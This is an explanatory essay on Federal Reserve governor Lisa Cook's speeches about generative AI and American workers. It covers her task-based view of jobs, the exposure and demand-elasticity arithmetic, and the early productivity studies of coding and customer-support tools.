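# Lisa Cook on what generative AI means for American workers

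## Who Lisa Cook is and why a central banker speaks about AI and jobs

Lisa D. Cook is an economist and, since 2022, a governor of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the central bank of the United States. Since September 2023 she has given a series of speeches on what artificial intelligence may do to American jobs and pay. She focuses mainly on generative AI, which produces text, code, images or other content, usually in response to written instructions. ChatGPT made the technology familiar in late 2022, and economists still disagree about how many jobs it will end, how many it will create, and who will lose out in the meantime. When Cook gave the first of these speeches, no other top Fed official had spoken in detail about AI's effects on the wider economy, according to Axios' *Top Fed official sees "cautious optimism" in economic impact of AI*.

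### From patents to the Federal Reserve

Cook came to the subject as a researcher on innovation. She studied at Oxford and earned a doctorate in economics at Berkeley, according to *Featured Researcher*, a profile from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a network of American economists. In *The Opportunities and Risks AI Presents for the Economy and Financial System*, Cook (2026) said she began working on patents and innovation during three postdoctoral years at Stanford and did such research for about twenty years before joining the Fed. She left a professorship at Michigan State University for the Board of Governors in May 2022, according to College of Charleston's *Lisa D. Cook*.

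Some of that research used AI as a tool. In a 2022 paper with Matt Marx and Emmanuel Yimfor, she used software that classifies images and text to identify the demographic characteristics of entrepreneurs, and found that investors underrate startups with Black founders in the early rounds of funding. She had already spoken on AI itself in September 2018, at the NBER's conference on the economics of AI in Toronto. In that talk, "The Consequences of AI-Based Decisions or Outsourcing Tasks When Humans Fail", she argued in part that people who can appeal a decision are entitled to know how someone reached it. This applies to loan applicants and defendants more than to employees, but her later speeches also focus on the person or firm using AI more than on the technology.

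### Why the Fed cares about jobs

Congress has given the Fed two goals, maximum employment and stable prices. They are known as the dual mandate, the term Cook (2026) uses in *Economic Outlook*. Maximum employment is roughly the most employment the economy can sustain without pushing inflation up. It has no fixed number, so policymakers have to estimate it.

In her September 2023 Toronto speech, *Generative AI, Productivity, the Labor Market, and Choice Behavior*, Cook (2023) described two ways AI affects the employment goal. First, it can make workers more productive. If a worker's output per hour rises by 3 percent, the employer can raise hourly pay by 3 percent without raising the labor cost of each unit of output, so wages can grow without pushing prices up. Second, it can replace workers, who may need months to find other work. Unemployment is higher while they look, even though spending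 has not fallen.

Cook (2025) extended the second point in *AI*, a July speech to the NBER's Summer Institute, by saying that AI could change the Fed's estimate of the natural rate of unemployment, the rate that remains when the economy is neither overheating nor short of demand. If the natural rate rose from 4 to 5 percent, a central bank that still believed it was 4 would take 5 percent unemployment as a sign of weak spending and cut interest rates, which would raise inflation. A governor therefore needs a view on AI and jobs to interpret the unemployment figures.

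Cook has views on AI and jobs, but interest rates act on the whole economy at once and cannot retrain individual workers. She told the Toronto audience that the Fed "does not have a role in setting policies to help workers directly", and in July 2025 she called a successful response to job disruption vitally important but outside the mandate of monetary policy. Cook (2026), in *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel*, said education and workforce policy were probably better suited to the task. Other parts of government control those policies, so her remarks about training are best read as advice to them.

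Cook's speeches carry a note that the views are her own and not necessarily those of her colleagues on the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates and on which she has one vote. Her view of AI does differ from that of Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chairman. Warsh has pointed to AI as a force that would let the economy grow faster without inflation, whereas Cook said in September 2026 that she did not expect the productivity gains in time to offset that year's price pressures (Irwin, 2026, *Fed's Cook warns AI's inflationary pressure to continue in the near-term*).

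What was an unusual topic for a governor in 2023 has since become official business. Warsh has set up a task force on AI, which held a conference in San Francisco on November 16, 2026. There he acknowledged that AI could cause widespread job loss, according to Rugaber (2026), in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*. (An executive order now requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" for AI, so the newest Fed documents use that term for the same thing.)

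### Is AI a general-purpose technology?

Much of Cook's outlook depends on how significant she thinks generative AI is. In Toronto she framed the choice as between "just another app" and "something more profound". Economists call the more profound kind a general-purpose technology, meaning one that spreads across the economy, keeps improving and makes further invention easier, as electricity did. An ordinary invention disrupts one trade, and its workers can move to others, but a general-purpose technology changes the work in most trades. It also raises incomes on a scale that no single product can.

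Cook took the three parts of that definition from a 2005 survey by the economists Boyan Jovanovic and Peter Rousseau and used them as tests.

The first test is wide use. Cook argued that generative AI makes communication more efficient, and that every industry involves communication. A worker still has to check and edit what the software drafts, but starts further along than with a blank page. That argument is about potential use, and early estimates of actual use varied widely. Cook (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Big Data, and the Path Ahead for Productivity*, cited a Census Bureau survey in which 5.5 percent of firms had used AI in the previous two weeks, and a McKinsey estimate that 72 percent used it in at least one part of the business. The two surveys measured different things and sampled differently, with McKinsey using a convenience sample. By July 2025 she could cite more than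 half a billion weekly users of ChatGPT. She also cited research by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who found that Americans had taken up generative AI faster than the personal computer outside work, but only about as fast at work, which is the more relevant comparison here.

The second test is steady improvement. In 2023, Cook called it an open question whether the recent burst of progress could last. She compared AI to computer chips, where hundreds of scientists and engineers had to solve hard problems for each new generation, even though Gordon Moore's prediction of sustained progress in electronics can look like a law of nature from a distance. Two years later she had fewer doubts, as the best scores on one index of AI benchmarks had almost doubled in twelve months and the leading AI laboratory had changed six times in half a year.

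The third test is whether the technology makes research more productive. In Toronto, she said AI could help researchers read and write up the literature, and might find patterns in data and suggest hypotheses they had missed. In July 2025 she still described most of this as yet to come. Nonetheless, this test seems to excite her most. She describes herself as a student of Paul Romer, whose theory of growth treats new ideas as the source of rising living standards. At Stanford in May 2026, Cook said she had been waiting for ideas to start arriving faster.

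Cook became more confident that AI would be a general-purpose technology. In September 2023 she said generative AI seemed "promising" as one, and in October 2024 she said it was "likely to become" one. By July 2025 she called AI "the next general-purpose technology" and spoke of an inflection point.

None of this determines when the gains will come. American factories first used the electric dynamo in the 1890s, but it did not lift manufacturing productivity until the 1920s because firms had to reorganize, retrain their staff and replace other equipment before they could benefit. Cook expects a shorter wait for AI because inventions now reach users faster than they did in the nineteenth century and computers are already widespread. A shorter wait would bring employers the gains sooner, but it would also give workers less time to adjust.

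### Jobs as bundles of tasks

To move from the whole economy to individual workers, Cook uses the task-based framework, which treats a job as a bundle of tasks, some of which a machine may take over. She credits it to the economist David Autor, and in particular to "The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change", a 2003 paper he wrote with Frank Levy and Richard Murnane. In *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for America's Workers?*, Cook (2024) says the framework explained that demand had moved away from jobs with many routine tasks since the 1970s because computers and other automation could do those tasks.

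Cook illustrates this with an advertising firm, where AI may draft the copy and images for a campaign. People still have to meet the client, form an impression and write the notes that go into the system, then revise the draft, present it and judge whether it succeeded. On this view, AI changes the mix of tasks in a job more often than it eliminates the job, and Cook said in October 2024 that it was hard to imagine whole positions becoming redundant. The example assumes that AI will remain unable to do the other tasks, and that those tasks will support as many jobs as before.

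Cook raised a further complication in July 2025. Earlier technology mostly automated work whose steps could be specified in advance, but AI extends to work that calls for judgment, where no such steps exist. The 2003 method works well enough here, since one can still list a job's tasks and ask which of them a machine can do, but the old rule of thumb that non-routine work is safe no longer holds.

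Cook says AI has the potential to "augment" such work, which means making the worker better at a task rather than automating it, where a machine does the task in the worker's place. A system able to exercise judgment could do either, and the framework alone can't be used to predict which. At Ohio State in September 2024 she therefore added three questions to ask about any job: how much of it AI can do, whether AI complements or replaces the worker, and how far demand grows as the product gets cheaper.

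### Cautious optimism

Cook said in Toronto that "economic history suggests cautious optimism", and she kept to roughly that position through July 2025. Her example was that when motor vehicles replaced horses, auto mechanics took the place of stable hands. A new technology displaces some labor, but it also raises productivity and incomes in the jobs it creates or assists. People with higher incomes buy more goods and services, which take labor to produce, so total demand for labor may rise.

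Cook expected many workers to gain a little and a smaller group to bear most of the losses, as skilled machinists did when computerized machine tools came in and clerical workers did with the personal computer. Her example doesn't show that the stable hands became the mechanics. On whether workers could make such a move, she said those with broad skills may well be able to, but for someone whose skill was grooming horses the answer may be "no". The history is therefore much better evidence about the number of jobs than about what happened to the people who held the old ones. It also covers only a few cases, and the optimism depends on AI resembling them.

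Cook's boldest prediction was that firms would probably want more knowledge workers, such as researchers and designers, because an hour of their work would now yield more. Some observers expected firms to need fewer, since each worker could do more in a day. Cook also expected strong demand for scientific and technical skills, and perhaps growing demand for social skills. She noted that a search for "generative AI" on the job site Indeed that week had found over 2,000 listings, with titles including "prompt engineer". The listings show little more than that new kinds of jobs existed, since 2,000 is a tiny number in a workforce of more than 150 million.

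Cook's prediction depends on a condition that she left out in Toronto. If each designer produces twice as much, a firm needs as many designers as before only if it can sell twice as much design. Cook added this condition a year later, in the last of her three questions. With it, the prediction could prove right for some occupations and wrong for others.

In July 2025 Cook was "cautiously optimistic". She thought AI would probably make workers more productive and change their tasks. She said it might also eliminate some jobs, with real pain for the people who held them, but that new tasks and occupations were appearing. She is less optimistic in her 2026 speeches, where she considers that the job losses may come first.

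### Whose choices decide

Cook said in Toronto that the pace and extent of change would depend on workers, managers and policymakers, and she does not treat any of these outcomes as fixed by the technology. "AI makes predictions, but AI does not make choices", she said. Students and colleges choose what to study and teach. Firms choose whether to invest in training, reorganization and new products. Governments choose how to support the hardest-hit groups.

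At Ohio State, Cook said that individual workers play a limited role in how AI affects their earnings and employment, and that a larger role belongs to firms, which can move affected staff into new roles or let them go.

Cook has watched the Fed, a large employer, make such choices from the inside. In July 2025, she drew on its experience to explain why AI adoption was slower than the technology's progress might suggest. She said that staff need training because the new tools are quite unlike the old ones, and that large organizations take time to learn because they do so by trying things out and sharing what they find. She also considered it sensible to hold back when a technique learned for this year's model may be useless with the next.

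This argument is a persuasive account of why the future is open, but it gives less ground for optimism than Cook sometimes draws from it. People may decide against the workers affected, and a firm whose competitors are cutting costs may feel it has little choice. The line between prediction and choice has also blurred since 2023, on her own evidence. In May 2026 she described Fed staff trying out AI systems that could "decide which analytical approaches to use" and finish complex tasks with minimal human help. People still decide whether to deploy such systems and what happens to the staff who did the work before. Her argument still holds because it depends on those decisions.

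### The main speeches

- September 22, 2023, Toronto: the three tests of a general-purpose technology, and "cautious optimism" about jobs.
- September 26, 2024, Ohio State University: her fullest statement on workers, with the three questions about any job.
- October 1, 2024, Atlanta: how firms turn AI into productivity, and why that takes time.
- July 17, 2025, Cambridge, Massachusetts: AI as the next general-purpose technology, with effects on both halves of the mandate.
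- February 4, 2026, Miami: a warning that job destruction may precede job creation.
- February 24, 2026, Washington: first signs of a transition in work, and the limits of interest rates as a response.
- May 27, 2026, Stanford: no conclusive evidence yet of losses preceding gains, in a speech mostly about the financial system.
- September 28, 2026, Oakland: limited evidence of widespread disruption to the labor market, by Irwin's account.
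- November 20, 2026, Santiago: the U.S. economy in global context, the subject given in Newsroom America's *Fed Governor Cook to Speak on U.S. Economy in Global Context* (2026).

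## Cook's three questions about any job

In the Ohio State speech, Cook asks of each job how exposed it is to AI, whether AI complements or substitutes for the worker, and what the demand is for its product. High exposure alone doesn't mean fewer jobs, because the other two factors can outweigh it.

### How exposed is the job?

Cook asks three questions to judge how exposed a job is to AI: what share of its tasks AI can do, how well AI does them compared with a typical worker, and how good the work has to be. By the share of tasks, a programmer is more exposed than a plumber. In 2024, AI could summarize a doctor's interview with a patient, suggest a diagnosis and draft a treatment plan, which is a good part of a consultation. Cook thought AI wrote the summary quite well but that doctors still tended to be better at diagnosis and treatment planning. A clinic can also tolerate some errors in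 a summary but very few in a diagnosis, so doctors were less exposed than a count of their tasks would imply.

She adds that people may hold AI to a higher standard than they hold each other, as with driverless cars. If so, a job may not be exposed to AI until some time after AI matches the average worker. It could then become exposed very quickly if a regulator or an insurer relaxed the standard, even with no change in the technology.

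Cook said that exposure would change as AI improved, and both of her examples are now out of date. The coding assistants she cited in 2024 sped up small pieces of work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code, through three generations of tools. They compared each adopter with a similar developer from a year earlier. Autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, raised the number of saved changes by about 40 percent. Adding agents that work alongside the developer raised the gain to 140 percent, and adding agents that work alone raised it to 180 percent.

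Microsoft reported in June 2025 that its diagnostic system had solved about 85 percent of a set of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Practicing doctors averaged 20 percent, but they worked without colleagues or reference books, which is unusual, and the cases were on paper. Still, it is no longer safe to assume that doctors diagnose better. Only the quality threshold in Cook's example still applies, since a hospital must decide how many wrong diagnoses it will accept from a machine and who is responsible for them.

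### What the 80 percent figure measures

In Toronto, Cook said that 80 percent of American workers "will see" at least some of their tasks transformed by generative AI. The figure comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), which uses "could" instead of "will" and sets a low threshold for counting a worker as affected.

The researchers started from a database that breaks 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks. Human raters and GPT-4 separately judged whether a language model could cut the time a person needs for each task by at least half with no loss of quality. A task counted in full if ChatGPT alone was enough, and counted half if it also required new software built around the model. Workers fall within the 80 percent if this total is at least a tenth of the tasks in their occupation. An occupation would therefore qualify if AI could speed up one in five of its tasks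 this much, even if all of them required software that didn't exist yet.

With a cutoff of half the tasks, the share of workers drops from 80 percent to 19 percent. The human raters put only 3 percent of workers above that cutoff when they considered the language models of the time without extra software.

The measure also differs from Cook's definition. It captures the time AI saves a person, who may still be doing the task, and Eloundou and colleagues don't try to separate help from replacement. Work passes their quality test if the recipient wouldn't notice or care that AI was involved, which leaves out any higher standard that people set for machines. The raters knew the models better than they knew most of the jobs. Barbers came out as fairly exposed, which Eloundou and colleagues attribute to not weighting tasks by importance. Later researchers have built other measures, and Brookings,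 a Washington research institute, notes that these disagree with one another.

None of this is a forecast of adoption, as the 2023 study states. Programming, one of the most exposed occupations, shows how far adoption can lag behind exposure. In *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, Raymond and Dillon (2026) studied 5,414 mostly large firms that already paid for GitHub's main product when its AI coding assistant, Copilot, went on sale to businesses in January 2023. Although these firms could buy Copilot from a supplier they already used, only 62 percent had bought at least one license by mid-2025. In a large firm, legal, security and purchasing staff all have to approve new software, and many firms put off approval until their next scheduled contract review.

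Raymond and Dillon measured the exposure of eight technical occupations by how much of the work described in job profiles was coding, from 47 percent for software engineers to 5 percent for design engineers. Even after firms adopted the tool, occupations with more coding did not see reliably larger falls in hiring. The falls were among junior staff in the coding-heavy occupations, and a score for the whole occupation would not have shown them.

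### Complement or substitute?

Cook's second question is about which tasks AI takes over. A litigator may have little direct exposure but can use legal research that AI has made cheaper, so AI is a complement. The doctor has more exposure but may also benefit, because AI takes over the summaries and leaves more time for patients. Cook expects AI to complement exposed workers who can give it their slow, low-value tasks and spend their time on the most valuable ones. She expects it to be more of a substitute where it can do the valuable tasks.

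Research on computers, an older technology, offers some support. Harford (2025), in *Whose job is safe from AI?*, describes work by David Autor and Neil Thompson on accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Both groups spent much of their time on arithmetic, tables and checking for discrepancies, and computers took over that work in both jobs, so the two would have had similar scores on a simple measure of exposure. Accounting clerks kept the more expert part of their job, and their wages rose, while inventory clerks lost the more expert part of theirs and their wages fell.

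Cook asks her question about jobs, but the answer can also differ between two people with the same job title. Freund and Mann, in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, point out that when a machine takes over one task, the remaining tasks matter more, so the effect on pay depends on the worker's other skills. A doctor who is especially good at diagnosis gains from automatic note-taking, but one whom colleagues valued for thorough notes may not.

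In software, people and AI still look like complements. Demirer and colleagues found that saved changes rose 180 percent, but the number of projects a developer worked on rose only 50 percent, and releases, the finished versions that go out to users, rose 30 percent. People still had to review the code and get it ready to ship. The study puts the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort at 0.25, far enough below one that extra machine-written code is worth little without extra human effort. This would change if AI became good enough to do the reviewing.

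Being a complement doesn't guarantee the doctor a job, however, unless enough extra patients come.

### The arithmetic of cheaper work

Cook's third question is about the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage rise in the quantity bought for each one percent fall in price. She says that if the elasticity of demand for software projects is greater than one, the extra projects will more than make up for the programming hours that AI saves on each.

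Her rule follows from a short calculation. Let *h* be the hours a project takes relative to before, and *e* the elasticity. Suppose that labor is the only cost, that hourly pay stays the same and that the whole saving goes into a lower price. The price then falls to *h* times its old level, and customers buy *h*^(−*e*) times as many projects. Total hours of work become

*h* × *h*^(−*e*) = *h*^(1 − *e*)

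If AI halves the hours per project, *h* is 0.5, and the results are as follows.

| Elasticity | Projects sold, relative to before | Total hours, relative to before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 141% | 71% |
| 1 | 200% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 283% | 141% |

The threshold of one depends on those assumptions, and the first is rarely true. Suppose that labor is half the cost of a project and that the other costs, such as computing and office space, stay fixed for each project. Halving the hours then cuts the price by only 25 percent. Customers must still buy twice as many projects to keep the programmers as busy as before, which requires an elasticity of about 2.4. With an elasticity of 1.5, which looked favorable in the table, total hours fall to 77 percent of their original level. The result is the same if labor is the only cost but the seller keeps half of the saving as profit.

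Cook's threshold is therefore too low for most products. When the savings are small, the break-even elasticity is roughly one divided by labor's share of the cost, so it is two when labor is half the cost and four when labor is a quarter.

Two other factors help the programmers. Cook notes that projects also arrive sooner, and customers may buy more for that reason as well as for the price. Hours per finished project may also fall by much less than half. If a developer working the same hours ships 30 percent more releases of the same size, as in the study by Demirer and colleagues, *h* is about 0.77. In the labor-only case with an elasticity of 0.5, total hours then fall to 88 percent of their original level instead of 71 percent.

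### How much more software do people want?

There are few direct estimates of the elasticity of demand for software. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) explains how cheaper development could make many small or temporary programs worth writing, but leaves the size of the response as an open empirical question. The closest estimates are for renting computing power, an input to software. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) cites one estimate of 1.2, for Amazon's cloud service in 2013, and another of about 0.5. These fall on either side of Cook's threshold, and both are well below 2.4.

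The employment data are more hopeful. Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t killed software developer jobs*, calculates that American software output, adjusted for price changes, has grown by about 9.3 percent a year. Output per developer grew by 6.0 percent a year from 2022 to 2025, so firms needed more developers, and their number reached a record 2.5 million in February 2026. Demand has clearly grown faster than productivity so far, but that doesn't prove that the elasticity is above one, because demand also grows for reasons unrelated to price. If software output would have grown by 5 percent a year at constant prices, only 4.3 points of the growth are due to cheaper software, and the implied elasticity is around 0.7.

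Bessen also warns that an elasticity can change. For more than a century, cheaper cloth brought so many new sales that textile employment grew even as machines took over most of the labor. By the mid-twentieth century people had enough cloth, and further price cuts no longer added much demand. Consumer software shows faint signs of something similar. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps since mid-2025 in most of the four marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of them. They could not observe the software that companies buy or write for themselves, which may be different.

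Hiring is the least encouraging part. Crane and Soto (2026), in *AI and Coder Employment*, find that employment of coders is still growing, but much more slowly since ChatGPT. Raymond and Dillon isolate the effect of GitHub Copilot by using the dates of firms' contract reviews, which GitHub had scheduled before Copilot went on sale. Firms with earlier reviews tended to adopt it sooner. They estimate that firms that adopted Copilot because of a review were hiring 29 percent fewer technical staff per quarter a year after that review. The uncertainty range is wide, from a 61 percent fall to a 9 percent rise, and total technical headcount did not detectably change.

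That estimate combines several effects. When coding gets cheaper, a firm may take on more software work, move tasks from one group of workers to another, and need less labor for each task. Raymond and Dillon measure only the net result, which may also reflect managers cutting hiring because of what they expected from AI. If the estimate is right, the extra work did not make up for the labor saved at these firms in the first year. Bessen's totals cover the whole country, including new and small companies, so both findings can be true.

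### Can AI take the whole bundle?

Most jobs combine several tasks, which gave Cook another reason to doubt that these jobs would vanish. Besides the advertising firm, in October 2024 she gave the example of customer service, where AI might answer routine requests and leave the unusual or important ones to people.

She cites as support a 2002 paper by Autor, Levy and Murnane on a large bank that had begun to process checks as digital images, but the paper fits her argument only in part. Two departments had the same technology and the same managers. In the one that dealt with problem checks, managers combined tasks into broader jobs that required more skill. In the one that processed deposits, computers replaced workers in core tasks, and the remaining jobs became narrower.

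Garicano, Li and Wu argue in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* that AI affects jobs differently depending on how costly it is to separate a task from the rest of the job. Cook's two examples probably differ in this way. A routine customer request can be handled separately from other work, so a company can send it to a machine and employ fewer people. The person revising an advertisement needs to remember what the client disliked in the meeting, so it would be expensive to have one person meet the client and another make the revisions.

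The bundle also gives less protection if AI can finish long pieces of work. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that an AI agent completes half the time, counted in the hours a human expert would need. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In Cook's argument, AI does one task and hands it back. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models what happens when AI does several tasks in a row, so that the worker needs only enough skill to check the final result. An advertising agency that once had someone approve the copy, then the images, then the layout might instead have someone approve only the finished campaign.

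A week-long task in METR's tests differs from a week of someone's job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, that they come with clear instructions and scoring, and that the humans used for comparison are new to the project. Agents do worse on messier work. In METR's November 2026 tests, AI models had to design new evaluations for METR's own researchers, who found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Meeting a client and judging whether a campaign has worked are closer to this messier work than to coding.

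So Cook's narrow claim that AI rarely makes a whole position redundant still looks right for many jobs, but it is much less reassuring about the number of people employed. If AI takes over 30 percent of the work of ten copywriters and the agency has no more clients than before, it still needs copywriters, but only seven. Bundling tasks into jobs may also protect some people at the expense of others. In the model from *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, the most expert job can stay intact while the less expert job that used to supply it with finished work disappears.

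### Jobs that use what AI makes cheaper

Cook is most confident about people who have little direct exposure to AI but use what exposed workers produce. She expects lower input costs to help these "downstream" jobs. She also expects new companies that sell things AI has made possible to add to total employment.

Cook's example, the litigator, is a strong one. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that legal research makes up 20 percent of the cost of a lawsuit and AI halves the price of that research. The lawsuit becomes 10 percent cheaper. Even with a price elasticity of demand of only 0.5, clients bring about 5 percent more lawsuits, and because each still takes as many hours in court, litigators have about 5 percent more work. The litigator gains from any rise in demand, whereas the researcher needed a large rise just to keep the same amount of work. The litigator's gain is small, though,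 when the cheaper input is a small part of the total cost.

Cook allows for one exception, where the cheaper input replaces labor in the downstream job. This exception could be large, since businesses often buy software to save on staff. A bank that pays less for programming may use the savings to automate work its clerks do now. The litigator's position would change too if the system that finds the precedents also wrote the brief.

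There is little evidence yet on which effect is larger. Raymond and Dillon looked at accountants, who use a lot of software but write very little of it. A year after a firm's Copilot review, its hiring of accountants was about 3.5 percent higher than at firms still waiting for their reviews, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. They ran the comparison to rule out a general hiring freeze, and a year is not long for cheaper code to lead to better accounting software.

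## Which workers gain, which lose and who can move to other work

An occupation can keep all its jobs while some of its workers lose pay or are replaced by other people. At Ohio State, Cook relied on three early studies of how AI affects individual workers' output. All three tested tools that help people with their work, and none measured pay.

### Three early studies and their successors

Cook said that customer support agents with an AI assistant resolved 14 percent more issues per hour. The figure comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), which followed 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by chat for a large software company. Of these, 1,636 got a tool built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. The tool suggested replies, which agents could use, edit or ignore. The company could train only a few people at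 a time, so teammates started on different dates. The researchers compared each agent's change in output with that of colleagues who did not yet have the tool. The main rollout was not randomized, although a pilot that assigned about 50 agents at random gave similar results.

In the version Brynjolfsson and colleagues published in 2025, the average gain is 15 percent, from about 2.0 issues resolved an hour to 2.3. Less skilled agents gained 30 percent. With the tool, agents two months into the job did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no tool. The best agents gained little, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly.

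The other two studies tested GitHub Copilot in its early, autocomplete form. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) hired 95 freelancers, mostly from India and Pakistan, to write a simple web server, and gave Copilot to 45 of them, chosen at random. Among those who finished, people with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and people without it took 161. Cook's remark that AI cut the time for a small project in half comes from this trial. The saving could plausibly be anywhere from 21 to 89 percent. Ten people dropped out of one group and fifteen out of the other, so the finishers may not be strictly comparable. Everyone started from the same short template, whereas most programmers work mainly on large programs that other people wrote. Less experienced programmers seemed to gain more, but that result fell just short of the usual threshold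 for statistical significance. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or GitHub, which Microsoft owns.

Kevin Zheyuan Cui and colleagues tested Copilot on real work. Cook put the increase in developers' weekly requests to add code to a project at 20 percent. The early version of the paper, which she cited, reported increases of 13 to 22 percent at Microsoft but only about 8 percent at the consulting firm Accenture, so her figure is near the top of the range. A later version added a third company, bringing the total to 4,867 developers, and estimated a 26 percent increase with a wide margin of error. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, notes that less experienced developers gained most in this study too, and that every study of a broader group has found a smaller effect than the Copilot trial with freelancers.

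Later trials have had mixed results. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), a randomized trial inside a company, found that developers were about 21 percent faster with AI. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and chose at random whether they could use AI for each task. They took 19 percent longer with AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. The freelancers in the Copilot trial underestimated their gain, guessing 35 percent when the measured figure was 56 percent, so workers' own estimates are a poor guide.

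METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools. It estimated that returning programmers were now 18 percent faster with AI and new recruits 4 percent faster, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. Many programmers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, which probably led METR to understate the gain. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba. AI improved conversations with customers but did not resolve more of their problems, and it disrupted the work of the best agents.

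Estimates of these gains are now mostly out of date, since programmers have moved from autocomplete to agents that raise their code output far more. The difference between novices' and experts' gains may last longer. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang found the same difference in an experiment with college-educated professionals who wrote short reports. AI cut their time by 40 percent, raised quality by 18 percent and helped the weakest writers most. Michael Barr, another Fed governor, cites that experiment in *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards or Drive Income and Wealth Inequality?* (Barr, 2026) as a reason to think AI could reduce inequality.

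The customer support study suggests why novices gain more. The tool helped most with moderately rare problems, because agents already knew the answers to common ones and the tool had too few examples of very rare ones. The gain therefore depends on how much the tool can add to what the worker already knows about the task. METR's programmers knew more about their projects than the AI of early 2025 could supply, and they gained nothing from using it. If this explains why novices gain more, the levelling of skills is temporary, and experts will gain too once the tools can supply knowledge they lack.

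### Why novices may not get the benefit

An agent who resolves 30 percent more issues benefits the employer but may not earn more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no pay data, but managers told them bonuses make up 20 to 40 percent of a typical agent's take-home pay and depend on targets such as chats per hour. The tool probably raised those bonuses at first. However, the managers also said companies commonly raise the targets when too many agents hit them, after which the agent does more work for the same money.

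The effect on hiring is just as uncertain. By the researchers' rough calculation, the company could handle the same number of questions with 12 percent fewer hours. It would need more agents only if better service led customers to ask for a lot more help. It might prefer to hire novices, now that they do nearly as well as experienced agents, or it might invest in a system that needs no agents.

Novices also become easier to replace. American contact centers lose around 60 percent of their agents each year, and finding and training a replacement costs $10,000 to $20,000. If a newcomer needs two months to reach a standard that used to take six, the employer loses less when someone quits and has less reason to pay people to stay. But the job seems to have improved. Customers were politer, and new agents with the tool were less likely to leave, although managers may have given the tool first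 to people they expected to keep.

The productivity gains in the study may also mean stronger competition from abroad for American support agents, a problem Cook doesn't mention. Of the agents in the study, 89 percent worked outside the United States, mainly in the Philippines. The tool made everyone's English more fluent and idiomatic, and the improvement was larger in the Philippines than in the United States.

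### When AI does the expert part

Cook also described the opposite case, in which AI performs tasks that used to require a lot of training. This lowers the value of workers' human capital, the skills and training that raise their pay, and she expects these workers to suffer the larger falls in earning power. Suppose a 45-year-old translator earns $20,000 a year more than she could in any other job. If AI halves that premium, she loses $10,000 a year, or $200,000 by age 65. A student who has not yet trained as a translator can choose another occupation. The loss is therefore greatest for people who have already trained and still have many working years ahead.

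Something like this may have happened to the best support agents. The developers trained the tool on past conversations and gave extra weight to those of top performers. Novices then got these methods through the tool's suggestions, so knowledge that had set the veterans apart became common. The same change can thus help novices and hurt veterans. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that companies may need to reward people for supplying such training examples, because agents who rely on the suggestions put less effort into finding new solutions.

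David Autor and Neil Thompson turned this into a general theory in their 2025 paper "Expertise". A job pays well if few people can do it. When a machine takes over the easy tasks, the remaining work is harder, so fewer people qualify and wages rise. When it takes over the expert tasks, more people qualify and wages fall, but more of them can find work in the occupation. Autor and Thompson measured expertise by how specialized the vocabulary was in American job descriptions from 1977 and 2018. Wages rose and employment fell in occupations that had lost inexpert tasks, while wages fell and employment rose in those that had lost expert tasks. They treat the amount of work left as a separate influence, so an occupation can lose its expert tasks and still shrink.

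This supports Cook's warning about human capital, but she left out that pay falls partly because new people enter the occupation, and for them the change is an opportunity. Customer support looks like an example, since the tool supplies much of the product knowledge that agents used to build up over months.

Programming may be going the other way. In the trials, juniors and seniors did the same work with and without AI, so juniors had more to gain. But an employer may reorganize the work, giving the basic code to AI and keeping people to design and review. That removes the part of the job that needs the least expertise, so experienced programmers become more valuable and beginners find it harder to get in. This would explain why Raymond and Dillon found that hiring of junior staff fell in coding-heavy occupations, even though juniors had gained most in the Copilot trials. Barr similarly predicts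 that AI will probably replace people whose only job was to write basic code, while helping the experts who oversee it and people with no training who want to write a program.

"Expertise" covers four decades in which computers usually took over part of a job and left the rest to people. If AI learns to do the expert and inexpert parts of an occupation at about the same time, workers in either group have less reason to be reassured by the theory.

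### Inequality

Cook has said fairly little about inequality in connection with AI. In the Ohio State speech, discussing the slowdown of 2024, she observed that less-educated and minority workers benefit more from a tight labor market and suffer more when the economy weakens. Measures of direct exposure to AI tend to be higher for educated and well-paid workers. In a Fed survey that Barr cites, 43 percent of workers with a graduate degree had used AI in the previous month, against 10 percent of those with a high school education or less. But if many office workers lost their jobs, they would spend less and some would apply for other people's jobs. On Cook's account of weak labor markets, less-educated workers would then be among the hardest hit, even in jobs with little direct exposure to AI, such as cleaning or warehouse work.

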